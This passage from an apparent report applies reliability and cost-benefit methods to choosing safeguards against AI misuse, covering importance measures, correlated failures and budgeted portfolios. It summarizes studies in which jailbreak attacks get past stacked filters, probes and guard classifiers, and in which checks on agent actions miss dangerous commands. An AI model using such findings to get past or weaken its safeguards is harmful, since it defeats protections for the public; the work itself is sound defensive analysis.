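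Ratios can also vary widely when the estimates behind them are uncertain. A table in the U.S. government's 2003 budget lists the cost per life-year saved by a rule on disinfection by-products as ranging from below zero to infinity. A cost below zero means the rule saves more money than it costs, and an infinite cost means it saves no life-years. A league table based on the midpoint of such a range would give the rule a precise rank that the evidence can't support.

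### Cost-based importance measures

Reliability engineers have also built costs directly into importance scores. These measures have different purposes, and most are not meant for deciding which upgrades to buy.

Wu and Coolen (2013), in *A cost-based importance measure for system components*, distinguish the cost of improving a part, the cost of repairing it when it fails, and the cost of the whole system failing. Their measure covers the repair and system-failure costs:

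Cost-based importance = −∂C / ∂R

Here C is the expected cost of maintaining the system over a set period, and R is the part's reliability, the chance that it works. The symbol ∂ stands for a small change with everything else held fixed. The minus sign makes the score positive when better reliability saves money. If a part has a high score, a small gain in its reliability cuts the cost of maintaining the system by a lot.

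Wu and Coolen applied the cost-based measure to a 600-kilowatt wind turbine over four years. Birnbaum importance ranks the main shaft first, followed by the generator, the gearbox and two bearings tied for fourth. The cost-based measure moves the gearbox from third to first. A gearbox failure costs about £144,000 in repairs and system losses, compared with about £56,000 for the main shaft.

The score also depends on how quickly engineers notice a failure. If they repair every failure at once, a part with a backup never brings the system down, so its failures cost only the repair. If a failure stays hidden until the backup fails too, the cost of the system failure counts as well. The same applies to AI safeguards. A developer that discovers a new jailbreak within hours can fix the filter while the access control still holds, but one that learns of it only from the harm bears the cost of both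 the harm and the fix.

In a simplified version for a single misuse attempt, let H be the cost of the harm, B the safeguard's Birnbaum importance, and c the cost of cleaning up after one failure of the safeguard, such as finding and patching the jailbreak. Each unit of extra reliability then saves H × B + c. Two safeguards with equal Birnbaum importance can therefore warrant different amounts of maintenance if their cleanup costs differ.

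This measure leaves out the price of the improvement. Wu and Coolen account for it separately, multiplying the change in maintenance cost per failure avoided by the number of failures avoided per extra unit of investment. The product is close to the ratio in this section, but it measures benefit as money saved rather than as a lower probability of harm.

Zhang, Huo and Kezunovic, in *A Novel Measure of Component Importance Considering Cost for All-Digital Protection Systems*, include the marginal cost of improvement, meaning the cost of the next small step. Their subject is the equipment that detects faults on a power network. They add the manufacturing cost, spread over the equipment's inspection periods, to the expected loss from failures, and ask how that total changes with each component's failure rate. In words:

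Importance = loss avoided by a small cut in the failure rate − cost of making that cut

The loss avoided is proportional to the component's Birnbaum importance. A positive score means that a more reliable component would lower the total cost. A negative score means that a cheaper, less reliable component would lower it, as long as the system still meets its requirements. A score of zero means that the component's current reliability minimises the total cost.

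In their case study, a failure of the protection system costs 600,000 dollars. The protective relay and the merging unit, which collects measurements and passes them on, have equal Birnbaum importance. That measure alone would suggest treating them alike. But the relay costs 10,000 dollars and the merging unit 5,000, and the scores are about −7,300 for the relay and +7,250 for the merging unit. The threshold rule for filters in the previous section also weighs benefit against cost, because a filter can be stricter than its benefit justifies.

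Scores of this kind are based on small changes. When Zhang and colleagues changed each failure rate by 10 percent and recalculated the total cost, the results matched the scores only approximately. An upgrade that cuts a failure probability from 0.10 to 0.02 is a much larger change. The linear formula gives its exact effect on risk, but its cost has to be estimated directly.

Liu, Wang and Si (2024) point out in *Solving algorithm design for the cost minimization reliability optimization model* that earlier cost-based measures need a well-defined rate at which cost changes with reliability, and that they ignore constraints on the system when ranking its components. The first limit matters for AI because a developer either retrains a filter or doesn't, so there may be no smooth cost curve from which to calculate a rate. The second matters because a constraint, such as a maximum probability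 of harm, can change which components are worth improving, since an inexpensive improvement has little value once the system meets the target. Liu and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need a smooth curve and accounts for a component's effect on the constraints as well as on cost. They use it to guide a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions, and report that it found the lowest-cost designs more efficiently than the alternatives they tested.

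| Measure | Question it answers | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Coolen | Which part's unreliability adds most to the cost of running the system? | Maintenance |
| Zhang and colleagues | Is this part too unreliable, or better than it needs to be? | Design |
| Liu and colleagues | Which part should change to meet a requirement at least cost? | Design to a target |
| Risk reduction per unit of cost | How much less likely does this purchase make the harm, for what it costs? | Buying upgrades |

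The inconsistent definitions that Rausand warns about affect cost-based measures too. Alla, Pahuja and Lather (2015), in *Risk Based Ranking Using Component Cost Importance Measure*, report that a 2011 paper by Xu, Zhao and Yang defined its cost importance measure one way and calculated it another, with errors in most of the derivatives. A developer using a score from a software package should check which quantity the package calculates.

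### When buying in order of the ratio works

The simplest way to use the ratio is to rank the upgrades by it and buy them in order until the money runs out. Pannell Discussions' *Ranking environmental projects 2* (2013), a blog post about conservation funding, recommends ranking projects by benefit divided by cost when the budget is limited. It describes subtracting costs from benefits, or ignoring costs, as a serious mistake.

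The rule works because moving a unit of the budget from an upgrade with a low ratio to one with a higher ratio reduces more risk at the same total cost, as long as the second upgrade can still use the money. The developer can keep making such moves until none of them helps. At that point, the last unit spent on each funded upgrade reduces risk by the same amount.

Comparing upgrades by risk reduction per unit of cost requires them to come in small steps, so that the developer can shift spending one unit at a time. It also requires that buying one upgrade doesn't change the scores of the others. Safeguards that back each other up don't meet the second condition. For example, once the developer has bought the access control upgrade, the filter's Birnbaum importance falls from 0.057 to 0.019.

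Equal returns on the last unit also do not guarantee a good result. Suppose the developer in the invented example had 3 units to spend and could buy any fraction of the filter and access control upgrades at a constant price per percentage point. Spending 1.875 units on the filter and 1.125 on access control would equalise the returns at a risk reduction of 0.00095 per unit, and the harm's probability would be 0.01178. Spending all 3 units on the filter would lower the probability to 0.01114. The split that equalises returns is the worst way to divide the 3 units, because improving one safeguard makes the other less important, so concentrating the spending reduces risk more.

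Equalising returns works when the cost of each further improvement to a safeguard rises fast enough to outweigh this effect. Zhang and colleagues assume a cost curve of this kind, with cost rising without limit as the failure rate nears its lowest achievable level. The cost of improving a filter may rise similarly, since the last few jailbreaks are usually the hardest to stop, but a developer would need data on its own filter to know.

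### Where the rankings fail

In the invented example, the ratio rule doesn't select the best upgrade when the budget is 3 units. It selects access control first, which costs 2 units and lowers the harm's probability to 0.0119. The remaining unit isn't enough for either of the other upgrades. Spending all 3 units on the filter upgrade would have lowered the probability to 0.01114, so the ratio rule achieves 83 percent of the reduction possible with that budget.

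With a budget of 5 units, ranking by importance alone does worse than the ratio rule. Supplier screening has the highest importance score of the three safeguards, so the importance ranking spends the whole budget on it and lowers risk to 0.011775. The ratio rule makes the right choice here. It buys the access control upgrade and then the filter upgrade, which together cost exactly 5 units and lower risk to 0.01038. The importance ranking achieves 74 percent of that reduction.

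Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, found a similar pattern in simulations. Simple risk scores that ignore cost sometimes achieved as little as 60 percent of the risk reduction possible for the same money. An index of risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100 percent at every budget except the smallest, which covered very few risks. The simulations assumed that opportunities to reduce risk did not interact, which favours all of these rules. A developer with three upgrades to choose from and 3 units to spend is in the small-budget case where Cox's index did less well, and its safeguards interact. Checking every affordable combination avoids both problems, and with three upgrades there are only eight combinations to check.

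### The ratio and net benefit

The ratio shows how far each unit of cost goes. It doesn't show whether the upgrade is worth its cost, or how much the developer should spend in total. Those questions need a value for avoiding the harm. Let V be the cost of one harm multiplied by the number of misuse attempts expected in the period, in the same units as the other costs. Then

Net benefit = V × fall in P − cost

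An upgrade is worth buying on its own if its ratio is greater than 1/V. In the invented example, this is true of access control if V is above about 526, the filter above about 658, and supplier screening above about 1,274.

The ratio and the net benefit can rank upgrades differently. If V is 1,000 and the developer can buy only one upgrade, access control has the higher net benefit, at 1.8 compared with 1.56 for the filter. If V is 2,000, the filter is ahead, at 6.12 compared with 5.6, although access control still has the higher ratio. The filter costs one unit more than access control and lowers the harm's probability by a further 0.00076, so it has the higher net benefit once V exceeds about 1,316.

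*Advice on Guidance* (Blomquist, 2025) endorses a warning in the draft revision of Circular A-4, the US government's instructions for analysing regulations, that benefit-cost ratios are not meaningful indicators of net benefits. The government rescinded the revised circular in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, but the warning still holds because it is a matter of arithmetic. It is compatible with the advice from Pannell Discussions, which is about dividing a fixed budget among many projects. Net benefit is the better guide when choosing one option rules out the others or when the size of the budget is undecided.

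Net benefit has another advantage when lost usefulness is involved. *The Green Book* notes that analysts can count an unwanted effect either as a cost or as a reduction in benefit, and that this choice changes the benefit-cost ratio but not the net value. With V at 1,000 in the invented example, the choice is enough to reverse the ranking:

| Treatment of lost usefulness | Filter | Access control |
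|---|---|---|
| Ratio, counted as a cost | 1.52 | 1.90 |
| Ratio, subtracted from the benefit | 2.56 | 2.20 |
| Net benefit, either way | 1.56 | 1.80 |

A sensible convention is to divide by whatever the budget limits. If the budget of 3 units covers both money and lost usefulness, both belong in the denominator, and access control has the better ratio. If the developer has a fixed sum of money and no cap on lost usefulness, it should subtract the lost usefulness from the benefit and divide by money. *The Green Book* has a measure of this type for governments, which subtracts costs borne outside the public sector from the benefits and divides by the cost to the public sector.

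The nuclear industry uses importance scores to find candidate safety improvements and net benefit to judge them. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Severe Accident Mitigation Alternatives (SAMA) Analysis* (2005), a guide for American plants renewing their licences, gives the example of listing all failures with a risk reduction worth above 1.005. Eliminating any failure below that threshold would reduce the frequency of reactor core damage by less than half a percent. The analyst then estimates the value of eliminating all severe accident risk, about $880,000 in the guide's worked example, and drops any improvement that would obviously cost more. For each remaining candidate, the analyst adds the improvement to the risk model, recalculates the risk and compares the value of the reduction with the cost. Past analyses suggest that the improvements worth buying are mostly procedural changes and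 minor equipment changes.

The NRC's *National Environmental Policy Act Cost-Benefit Analysis Guidance*, written for the American nuclear regulator's own reviews, follows the same sequence. It suggests a Fussell-Vesely score above 0.005 as one way to find candidate improvements. Reviewers then add up the avoided costs of public exposure, worker exposure, property damage and cleanup, and subtract the cost of the improvement. Only candidates with a positive result go on to a more detailed analysis.

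This procedure lets a developer rule out clearly poor options with a rough calculation before spending time on precise estimates. It works less well when several candidates pass. In the invented example with V at 1,000, the filter and access control upgrades have net benefits of 1.56 and 1.8. Buying both costs 5 units and lowers the harm's probability by 0.00532, for a net benefit of only 0.32, far less than that of access control alone.

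## Why the effects of safeguards do not add up

In the invented example, the filter upgrade alone lowers the harm's probability by 0.00456, and the access control upgrade alone lowers it by 0.0038. These reductions add up to 0.00836, but buying both upgrades lowers the probability by only 0.00532, or 64 percent of that sum. Each separate figure is correct when the other safeguards stay as they are, but a developer that buys both upgrades changes two safeguards.

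### Substitutes

Two upgrades are substitutes if together they reduce risk by less than the sum of what each would do alone. Upgrades to safeguards that back each other up are substitutes in this sense. Upgrading access control lowers the filter's Birnbaum importance from 0.057 to 0.019, so the filter upgrade reduces risk by 0.00456 if it comes first but by only 0.00152 if it comes second.

The shortfall is the product of the two cuts in failure probability and the chance that the harm then depends on this pair, which means that the outside model has not helped and supplier screening has failed:

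Shortfall = 0.08 × 0.20 × (0.95 × 0.20) = 0.00304

Small changes hardly interact. If each upgrade cut its failure probability by one percentage point, the combined effect would fall short of the summed gains by about 2.5 percent. The shortfall matters for much larger changes, such as retraining a filter or introducing identity checks. Supplier screening is also a substitute for these two, though a weaker one. Together, the three upgrades lower risk by 0.0079, while their separate effects sum to 0.0123.

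The filter's share of the 0.00532 therefore depends on which upgrade the developer buys first. If the developer buys the filter first, it accounts for 0.00456 and access control for 0.00076. If access control comes first, it accounts for 0.0038 and the filter for 0.00152. A price list that scores each upgrade separately uses the bought-first figure for both.

Improving one safeguard can leave the performance of the whole system unchanged. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks that decide whether an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) may take an action. The test set had 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which the checks should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent. But when Yang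 combined the rule set with any three of the judges, the extra rules caught nothing that the combination had missed without them.

### Complements

Two upgrades are complements if together they reduce risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. The fault tree contains weak complements because the AI system and the outside model are alternative sources of help. If the probability of help from the outside model fell from 0.05 to 0.02, the filter upgrade would reduce risk by 0.0047 instead of 0.00456.

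The effect is much stronger when misusers choose their route. In a separate invented case, a misuser can take either of two routes, each with a 0.3 chance of success, and picks the easier one. Upgrading the safeguards on one route to lower its chance to 0.1 does not reduce the risk, because the misuser takes the other. Upgrading both lowers the misuser's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.1, removing two-thirds of the risk. But when scored one at a time, each upgrade has zero risk reduction per unit of cost, so a developer that relies on those scores buys neither.

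In general, strengthening the safeguards on the easiest route lowers the best available chance of success by the size of the cut or by the gap to the next easiest route, whichever is smaller. If two routes had success chances of 0.3 and 0.25, cutting the first to 0.1 would lower the best available chance by only 0.05, because the second route would remain at 0.25.

The running example assumes that misusers try both sources of help. If they knew the odds and tried only the better one, they would go to the outside model, and the probability of the harm would be 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010. The filter and access control upgrades would then not reduce it, even together. Supplier screening would still help, since a misuser needs the material whichever model gave the advice. Real misusers probably fall somewhere between these cases. Someone with plenty of time can try everything, while someone afraid of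 being caught may make only one attempt. An analyst has to decide which kind of misuser matters most before estimating what an upgrade is worth.

### Safeguards that fail together

The calculations so far treat the basic events as independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much can depend on that assumption for alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model itself behave safely. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, but one time in ten when they always fail in the same cases, so that nine of the ten techniques add nothing.

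Most real cases lie between those two. For two safeguards that face the same attempts, with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their failures, the probability that both fail is exactly

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With no correlation, only the first term remains, which is the product the AND gate uses. In the example, the filter fails with probability 0.10 and the access control with probability 0.30. If the correlation is 0.3, both fail with probability 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.137 = 0.071, more than twice the 0.03 in the tree, and the harm's probability rises from 0.0157 to 0.0235. A correlation of 0.3 is more than half the highest possible value for these two safeguards, which is 0.51. Above that, both would fail together more often than the filter fails at all.

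Correlation also makes the access control less valuable and improving the filter more valuable. Of every 100 attempts, 10 beat the filter. The access control stops 7 of those 10 if failures are independent, but only about 3 if the correlation is 0.3. After the filter is upgraded, only 2 attempts in 100 beat it, so the number that beat both safeguards falls from about 7 to at most 2. The tree that assumes independence gives a smaller fall, from 3 to 0.6.

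The value of the access control upgrade becomes much harder to estimate. Of every 100 attempts, 30 get past the existing access control, and the filter stops about 23 of those. The upgrade stops 20 of the 30, but if the filter already stops all 20, the risk does not fall at all. In the previous section, the ratio for access control was 25 percent higher than the ratio for the filter, but a moderate correlation is enough to make that lead unreliable.

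Engineers have known for decades that components built separately can still fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested programs that different people had written independently to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Nogueira and colleagues recently found the same pattern in programs written by twelve language models. Combining five of the programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent.

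Yang found correlated failures among the judges too. Two of them each missed 10.5 percent of the dangerous actions. If their failures had been independent, the share that both missed would have been about 1.1 percent, but it was 5.2 percent. Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The rule set and one of these judges both missed 1.3 percent of the actions, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their failures were independent. Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers, each failing at the pair's average rate, that would miss the same share of actions. When only outright blocks counted as stops, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus a judge were worth about 1.9 to 2.1.

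These results suggest pairing safeguards that work in different ways, but only tentatively. Yang wrote the rule-based system and tuned it partly on these test cases, and no attacker adapted to the checks. On a set of cloud-computing actions, the standard rules were nearly independent of the judges but not much use, since they missed 53 percent. On test cases from another team, every check missed most of the dangerous commands, and the rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

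Some analyses assume a correlation instead of measuring one. In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) estimates that an attack on a proposed government chatbot would get past four safeguards with probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05, and multiplies these to get a 0.045 percent chance of getting past all four. The fourth safeguard is human review, and the reviewers mostly see what the other safeguards flag. An attack that gets past the first three may never reach them, and without the reviewers the product is 0.9 percent, twenty times higher. Patil also gives a formula that allows for correlation, but for moderate correlation it gives about 1.2 percent, while the paper's table gives 3.5 percent.

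### Seven safeguards tested together

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, an August 2026 study, tested directly whether safeguards around a language model fail together. It applied seven safeguards to each of two open-weight (publicly downloadable) models. Two safeguards look for unusual text. A guard classifier, itself a language model, judges whether a request or answer is harmful. Two probes read the protected model's internal activity, and an added instruction makes that model more likely to refuse. The last safeguard runs several slightly altered copies of a request and takes a vote.

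The researchers separate three quantities that people often confuse:

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it tells a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts adapted to it | Whether the same harmful requests can get past both safeguards |
| Joint failure | Give both safeguards the same prompts | The probability in the two-safeguard formula |
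| Failure of the assembled stack | Attack all the safeguards at once | The protection that the developer actually has |

How well safeguards work separately doesn't determine how well they work together. An attacker may be able to get the same harmful request past each of two safeguards, but only by wording it differently for each. Even a wording that gets past each safeguard separately may fail when they run in sequence, because some safeguards change what the later ones see.

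To get a baseline for shared vulnerability, the researchers ran the same automated attack several times against a model with no safeguards and compared which of 100 harmful requests succeeded. The correlation between two runs averaged 0.62, based on three estimates that ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. The 15 pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard classifier had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Although these correlations are high, only five exceeded 0.62, by at most 0.026, so the researchers could not distinguish any pair from two runs of the attack with no safeguards.

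This doesn't mean the safeguards were independent. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguards surround the model, and adjusting for that removed 71 percent of the average correlation. The study therefore gives developers no basis for saying which of these safeguards work best together.

The test of joint failure had a different problem. Two safeguards blocked none of 800 attack prompts, and two others blocked only 7 and 30. The first two agreed perfectly because neither blocked anything. A developer who saw only the correlation might conclude that one of them was redundant, when both were useless against this attack.

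When the researchers attacked the assembled stack with the guard classifier left out, the attack succeeded on 57 percent of requests. Based on the separate tests, the expected rate was 47 percent, the share of requests that got past all six safeguards when each was tested alone. The attack succeeded on 74 percent of requests against the bare model and 65 percent against the best single safeguard, so the stack improved on the best safeguard by 8 percentage points instead of the expected 18. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

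The guard classifier was by far the strongest safeguard under the first attack, letting through only 3% of attempts. Under a second automated attack, which worked differently and made about a thirtieth as many tries per request, it let through 19%, little better than the bare model's 22%. The added instruction had no effect on the first attack but cut the success rate to 7% under the second, the lowest of any safeguard. A developer that tested with only one of these attacks would have chosen a safeguard that did little against the other.

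These numbers do not transfer directly to a commercial system. Both models date from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters, and the study covers only single requests. The researchers deliberately chose a main model that was weakly trained to refuse, because they could not study joint failures if attacks never succeeded. On the second model, which refuses more readily, attacks succeeded so rarely that the baseline estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.50 and the pairwise comparison was uninformative. The result for the six-safeguard stack held on that model, where 6.3 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with a predicted 1.3 percent. The finding that separate tests overstate a stack's protection is therefore better supported than the failure to find good pairs.

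Evidence from a commercial developer also suggests that some pairs are better than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining two classifiers of different sizes improved detection only modestly, while combining a classifier with a probe improved it more. From the correlations between the scores, they concluded that the probe picks up signals that the classifiers miss. But on the main model in the August study, neither probe blocked any of the prompts that the first attack had adapted to it. Whether a probe adds useful protection to another safeguard depends on how its developer trained it and who is attacking.

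### False blocks do not add up either

When two safeguards can each block a request, the share of harmless requests they block together is

Combined false blocks = f₁ + f₂ − share that both block

Here f₁ and f₂ are the separate shares. If two filters each block 5 percent of harmless requests, the total is 5 percent if they block the same ones and 10 percent if they never overlap. With the provider floor described earlier, a company cannot remove the first of the two layers. Safeguards protect less than expected when they miss the same attacks, but they also reduce usefulness less than expected when they block the same harmless requests.

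The formula assumes that each safeguard behaves the same way in a stack as it does alone. The August study tested this on 100 harmless prompts. When the safeguards were applied one at a time, the model refused 60 of the prompts with at least one of them. Independent refusals would have covered 81, so the safeguards overlapped a lot. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that the model had not refused with any single safeguard. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the predicted refusal rate was 90 percent and the actual rate was 99.5 percent (398 prompts).

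According to the researchers, the effects do not add up because two of the safeguards change the request or the model's instructions instead of simply blocking. The model may then refuse something it would otherwise have answered, and the probes read internal activity that those changes have already altered.

The same figures show that measuring each safeguard's refusals separately can mislead. The guard classifier alone refused 26 of the 100 harmless prompts, which would rank it among the safeguards that cause more refusals. Adding it to the other six raised refusals only from 82 to 83 and cut successful attacks from 57 to 2 percent. A developer that started with the guard classifier and added the other six would have raised refusals from 26 to 83, while attack success fell from 3 to 2 percent, a difference too small for the test to detect. That comparison uses only the first attack, and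 the added instruction might have been worth including against the second.

The computation that safeguards require sometimes does add up. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured four defences against attackers who plant false entries in an AI agent's stored memory. One added 1.5 percent to the amount of text the model had to process, another added 3.0 percent, and the other two added nothing. All four together added 4.5 percent, because each check ran on its own share of the traffic, whatever the others did. By contrast, the small first classifier in Anthropic's two-stage system determines how much traffic reaches the second, which uses more computation. Making the first stage more selective would therefore reduce the computation used by the second.

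### Repairing the price list

The price list in the invented example is accurate for the first purchase and out of date after it. The table gives the risk reduction per unit of total cost before and after the developer buys one upgrade:

| Upgrade | First purchase | After access control | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.00152 | 0.00051 | bought |
| Access control | 0.00190 | bought | 0.00038 |
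| Supplier screening | 0.00079 | 0.00060 | 0.00056 |

Supplier screening initially ranks last of the three safeguards in benefit per unit of cost. Once the developer buys either of the other two, supplier screening becomes the better remaining purchase by that measure, because the other two overlap heavily with each other and much less with supplier screening.

The cost column can go out of date too. The previous section gave the filter and access control together a net benefit of 0.32, with avoiding the harm valued at 1,000. Their separate losses of usefulness add up to 2.5 units. If false blocks in the combined system raised that total by 13 percent, the net benefit would disappear. In the August study, the stack refused 38 percent more harmless prompts than expected from its individual safeguards. Those safeguards were unusual and the model was old, so the figure is weak evidence about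 this pair, but it shows that a 13 percent error is quite possible.

The combined effect of safeguards that only block is fairly easy to measure. The developer runs all of them on the same stored attempts and records every decision, even after one has blocked, because otherwise it would not know what the later safeguards would have done. From this record, the developer can count how many attempts, and how many harmless requests, get past any combination. Yang recommends deciding in advance what counts as a stop. One judge missed 1.4 percent of dangerous actions if referring a case to a human counted as a stop, and 9.8 percent if it did not. He also recommends logging which model answered each call, since the provider used a different version from the one he requested for 50 of one judge's 112 batches.

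An access control screens people as well as requests, so stored prompts are not enough to test it. A developer can ask the red-teamers who have beaten the filter to try the access control too, and use their success rate in the fault tree. In the correlated version of the example, that rate would be 0.71 instead of 0.30. Safeguards that change the request or the model's instructions need to be tested in the assembled system, with and without each candidate upgrade. The August study supports adding a run with no safeguards, a second kind of attack, and at least three runs of the same attack. On its second model, a third run reversed the apparent result of the first two. Harmless test requests should come from the groups most likely to lose access, for the reasons given in the section on costs.

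This works only if safeguards fail often enough for the failures to be counted. A few hundred attempts are enough to tell a joint failure rate of 0.03 from one of 0.071. Red-teamers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final classifier system, which is too few to measure how often its failures coincide with another safeguard's. A developer can still put an upper limit on the joint failure rate, because two safeguards cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. In the example, the filter and the access control fail together with probability at most 0.10, so the probability of harm is at most 0.029, compared with 0.0157 if they fail independently.

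## Choosing a whole portfolio under a budget

Each purchase changes how much the remaining upgrades would lower the harm's probability, so a developer with a budget has to compare whole portfolios, meaning sets of upgrades bought together. For each portfolio, the developer adds up the costs and recalculates the harm's probability with all of those upgrades in place. The best portfolio is the one within the budget that gives the lowest probability.

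Each upgrade is a yes-or-no choice. In the invented example, let f, a and s equal 1 if the developer buys the filter, access control or supplier screening upgrade, and 0 if it does not. The problem is then:

Minimise P = (0.05 + 0.95 × (0.10 − 0.08f) × (0.30 − 0.20a)) × (0.20 − 0.05s)

Subject to 3f + 2a + 5s ≤ budget

The first bracket is the chance that the misuser gets help from either source, and the last is the chance that supplier screening fails.

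The combined effect of several safeguards isn't the sum of their separate effects, so choosing a portfolio under a budget differs from the plain knapsack problem, in which a hiker fills a bag of limited capacity with the items whose values have the largest sum. Treating the effects as additive can lead to the wrong purchase. With a budget of 7 units, the separate effects of the filter and access control upgrades sum to 0.00836, and those of access control and supplier screening to 0.007725. A knapsack calculation would therefore choose the filter and access control, which leave the harm's probability at 0.01038. Access control and supplier screening would have lowered it to 0.008925.

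The knapsack method would work if every route to the harm required all the safeguards to fail. The harm's probability would then be a single product, and its logarithm would be a sum, so each upgrade would have a fixed value. In the example, the outside model gives the misuser a route around the filter and the access control, so this condition does not hold.

Real choices usually come with constraints besides the budget. Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2019), in *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for the prevention of time-dependent accident scenarios*, include several in a model of industrial accidents. Some options exclude each other, some rules demand at least one option from a group, and a regulator may cap the probability of a particular failure. With x and y standing for two yes-or-no choices, the constraints look like this:

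| Constraint | Form | Example for AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| At most one of two | x + y ≤ 1 | A filter that refuses blocked requests, or one that hands them to a weaker model |
| One requires the other | x ≤ y | A lenient filter setting for verified researchers requires identity checks |
| At least one of two | x + y ≥ 1 | A rule that a developer must screen either its users or their requests |
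| Limit on risk | probability ≤ limit | A legal maximum for the chance that a safeguard fails |

### The eight portfolios of the invented example

The three upgrades allow eight portfolios:

| Portfolio | Cost | Harm's probability | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0157 | Yes |
| Access control | 2 | 0.0119 | Yes |
| Filter | 3 | 0.01114 | Yes |
| Supplier screening | 5 | 0.011775 | No |
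| Filter and access control | 5 | 0.01038 | Yes |
| Access control and supplier screening | 7 | 0.008925 | Yes |
| Filter and supplier screening | 8 | 0.008355 | Yes |
| All three | 10 | 0.007785 | Yes |

A portfolio is efficient if no other portfolio has less risk at the same or lower cost, or costs less with the same or lower risk. Supplier screening alone is not efficient because the filter alone costs less and leaves less risk. The other seven portfolios are efficient, and the best one depends on the budget.

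The best portfolio for a larger budget does not always contain the best one for a smaller budget. With 5 units, the developer should buy the filter and access control upgrades. With 7 units, it should buy access control and supplier screening, and leave the filter as it is. This matters when money arrives in instalments. A developer that spends 5 units now on the best portfolio and receives 2 more next year can't afford supplier screening, so it can't use the extra money. If it expects the second payment, it could buy only access control now and save the other 3 units for supplier screening. The harm's probability would then fall to 0.008925 next year, but until then it would be 0.0119 instead of 0.01038.

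A legal minimum can also increase risk. If a law required the access control upgrade, the developer could no longer afford the filter upgrade with its 3 units, and the harm's probability would be 0.0119 instead of 0.01114. The law would still reduce risk if it made a developer spend money it would otherwise have kept.

### The core index

The core index of an upgrade is the share of efficient portfolios that contain it. Liesiö, Mild and Salo developed it for selecting projects. The developer can buy an upgrade with a core index of 1 before settling anything else, because it is in every efficient portfolio, and can drop an upgrade with a core index of 0, because it is in none.

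In the invented example, the core index is 4/7 for the filter, 4/7 for access control and 3/7 for supplier screening. These values don't settle whether to buy any of the upgrades, and no values could when the calculation covers every budget from zero up. Buying nothing is then always efficient because no portfolio costs less, so no upgrade's index can reach 1. Buying everything is also efficient if each upgrade lowers the risk at least a little, so no upgrade's index can fall to 0.

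The index becomes useful when the developer roughly knows its budget. Supplier screening is in all three efficient portfolios that cost 7 units or more and in none of the four that cost less. A developer that expects to spend at least 7 units can therefore start talks with suppliers before deciding between the other two upgrades.

### From a fault tree to a list of efficient portfolios

Listing portfolios by hand is practical for three upgrades but not for thirty. In *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems*, Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017) proposed a computational method as an alternative to importance measures. They tested it on the airlock of a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design of nuclear power plant. The airlock keeps the pressure inside the reactor vault lower than outside, so contaminated air doesn't escape.

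Slides on the same case, *Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization* (Mancuso, Compare and colleagues, 2017), divide the method into four steps. The analyst first converts the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each event has a table with the probability of each of its states for every combination of its causes' states. For an AND gate, the table gives the event a probability of 1 if all its causes have occurred and 0 otherwise, so the conversion loses no information.

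The tables can also hold information that gates can't. The airlock's fault tree has separate events for minor and major pipe leaks, and the network treats them as states of a single event. An AI developer could likewise give a filter three states: blocking an answer, letting part of it through, and letting it all through. The developer could also draw an arrow from the filter to the access control. In the correlated version of the invented example, the access control would fail with probability 0.71 if the filter had failed and about 0.25 if it had held, so its overall failure probability would still be 0.30.

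Next, the analyst fills in the probabilities from the fault tree, from statistics and from experts. The airlock has nine basic failure events: the pressure equaliser valve, the doors, the seals, the gearbox, minor and major pipe leaks, the exhaust pipe, an empty tank and a failed tank. The analyst then lists the possible upgrades, each with a yearly cost and its effect on the tables. The valve has three:

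| Upgrade to the valve | Yearly cost | Valve's failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Calibration test | 30 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Sensor | 40 | 1 in 1 million |
| Both together | 60 | 1 in 100 million |

In the model, the calibration test alone divides the failure probability by 10 and the sensor alone divides it by 100. Together they divide it by 10,000, rather than the 1,000 obtained by multiplying their separate effects, and they cost 60 instead of 70. Mancuso and colleagues therefore treat the combination as a separate option and allow at most one option per event. An AI developer that has tested two changes to a filter together can do the same.

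In the last step, a search program finds the portfolios that minimise the risk. It starts from the empty portfolio and adds upgrades one at a time in a fixed order. Whenever it reaches a portfolio that meets all the constraints, it saves that portfolio unless one already saved is better, and deletes any saved portfolios that are worse than the new one. When it can go no further, it removes the latest upgrade and tries the next one.

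The program saves time by abandoning a branch once no later addition could make the portfolio feasible. Suppose the developer in the invented example has a budget of 4 units and the program starts with supplier screening. That upgrade alone costs 5 units, so the program skips the three larger portfolios that contain it. If a portfolio breaks an "at least one" rule, the program continues, because a later addition may satisfy the rule.

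### The airlock and risk reduction worth

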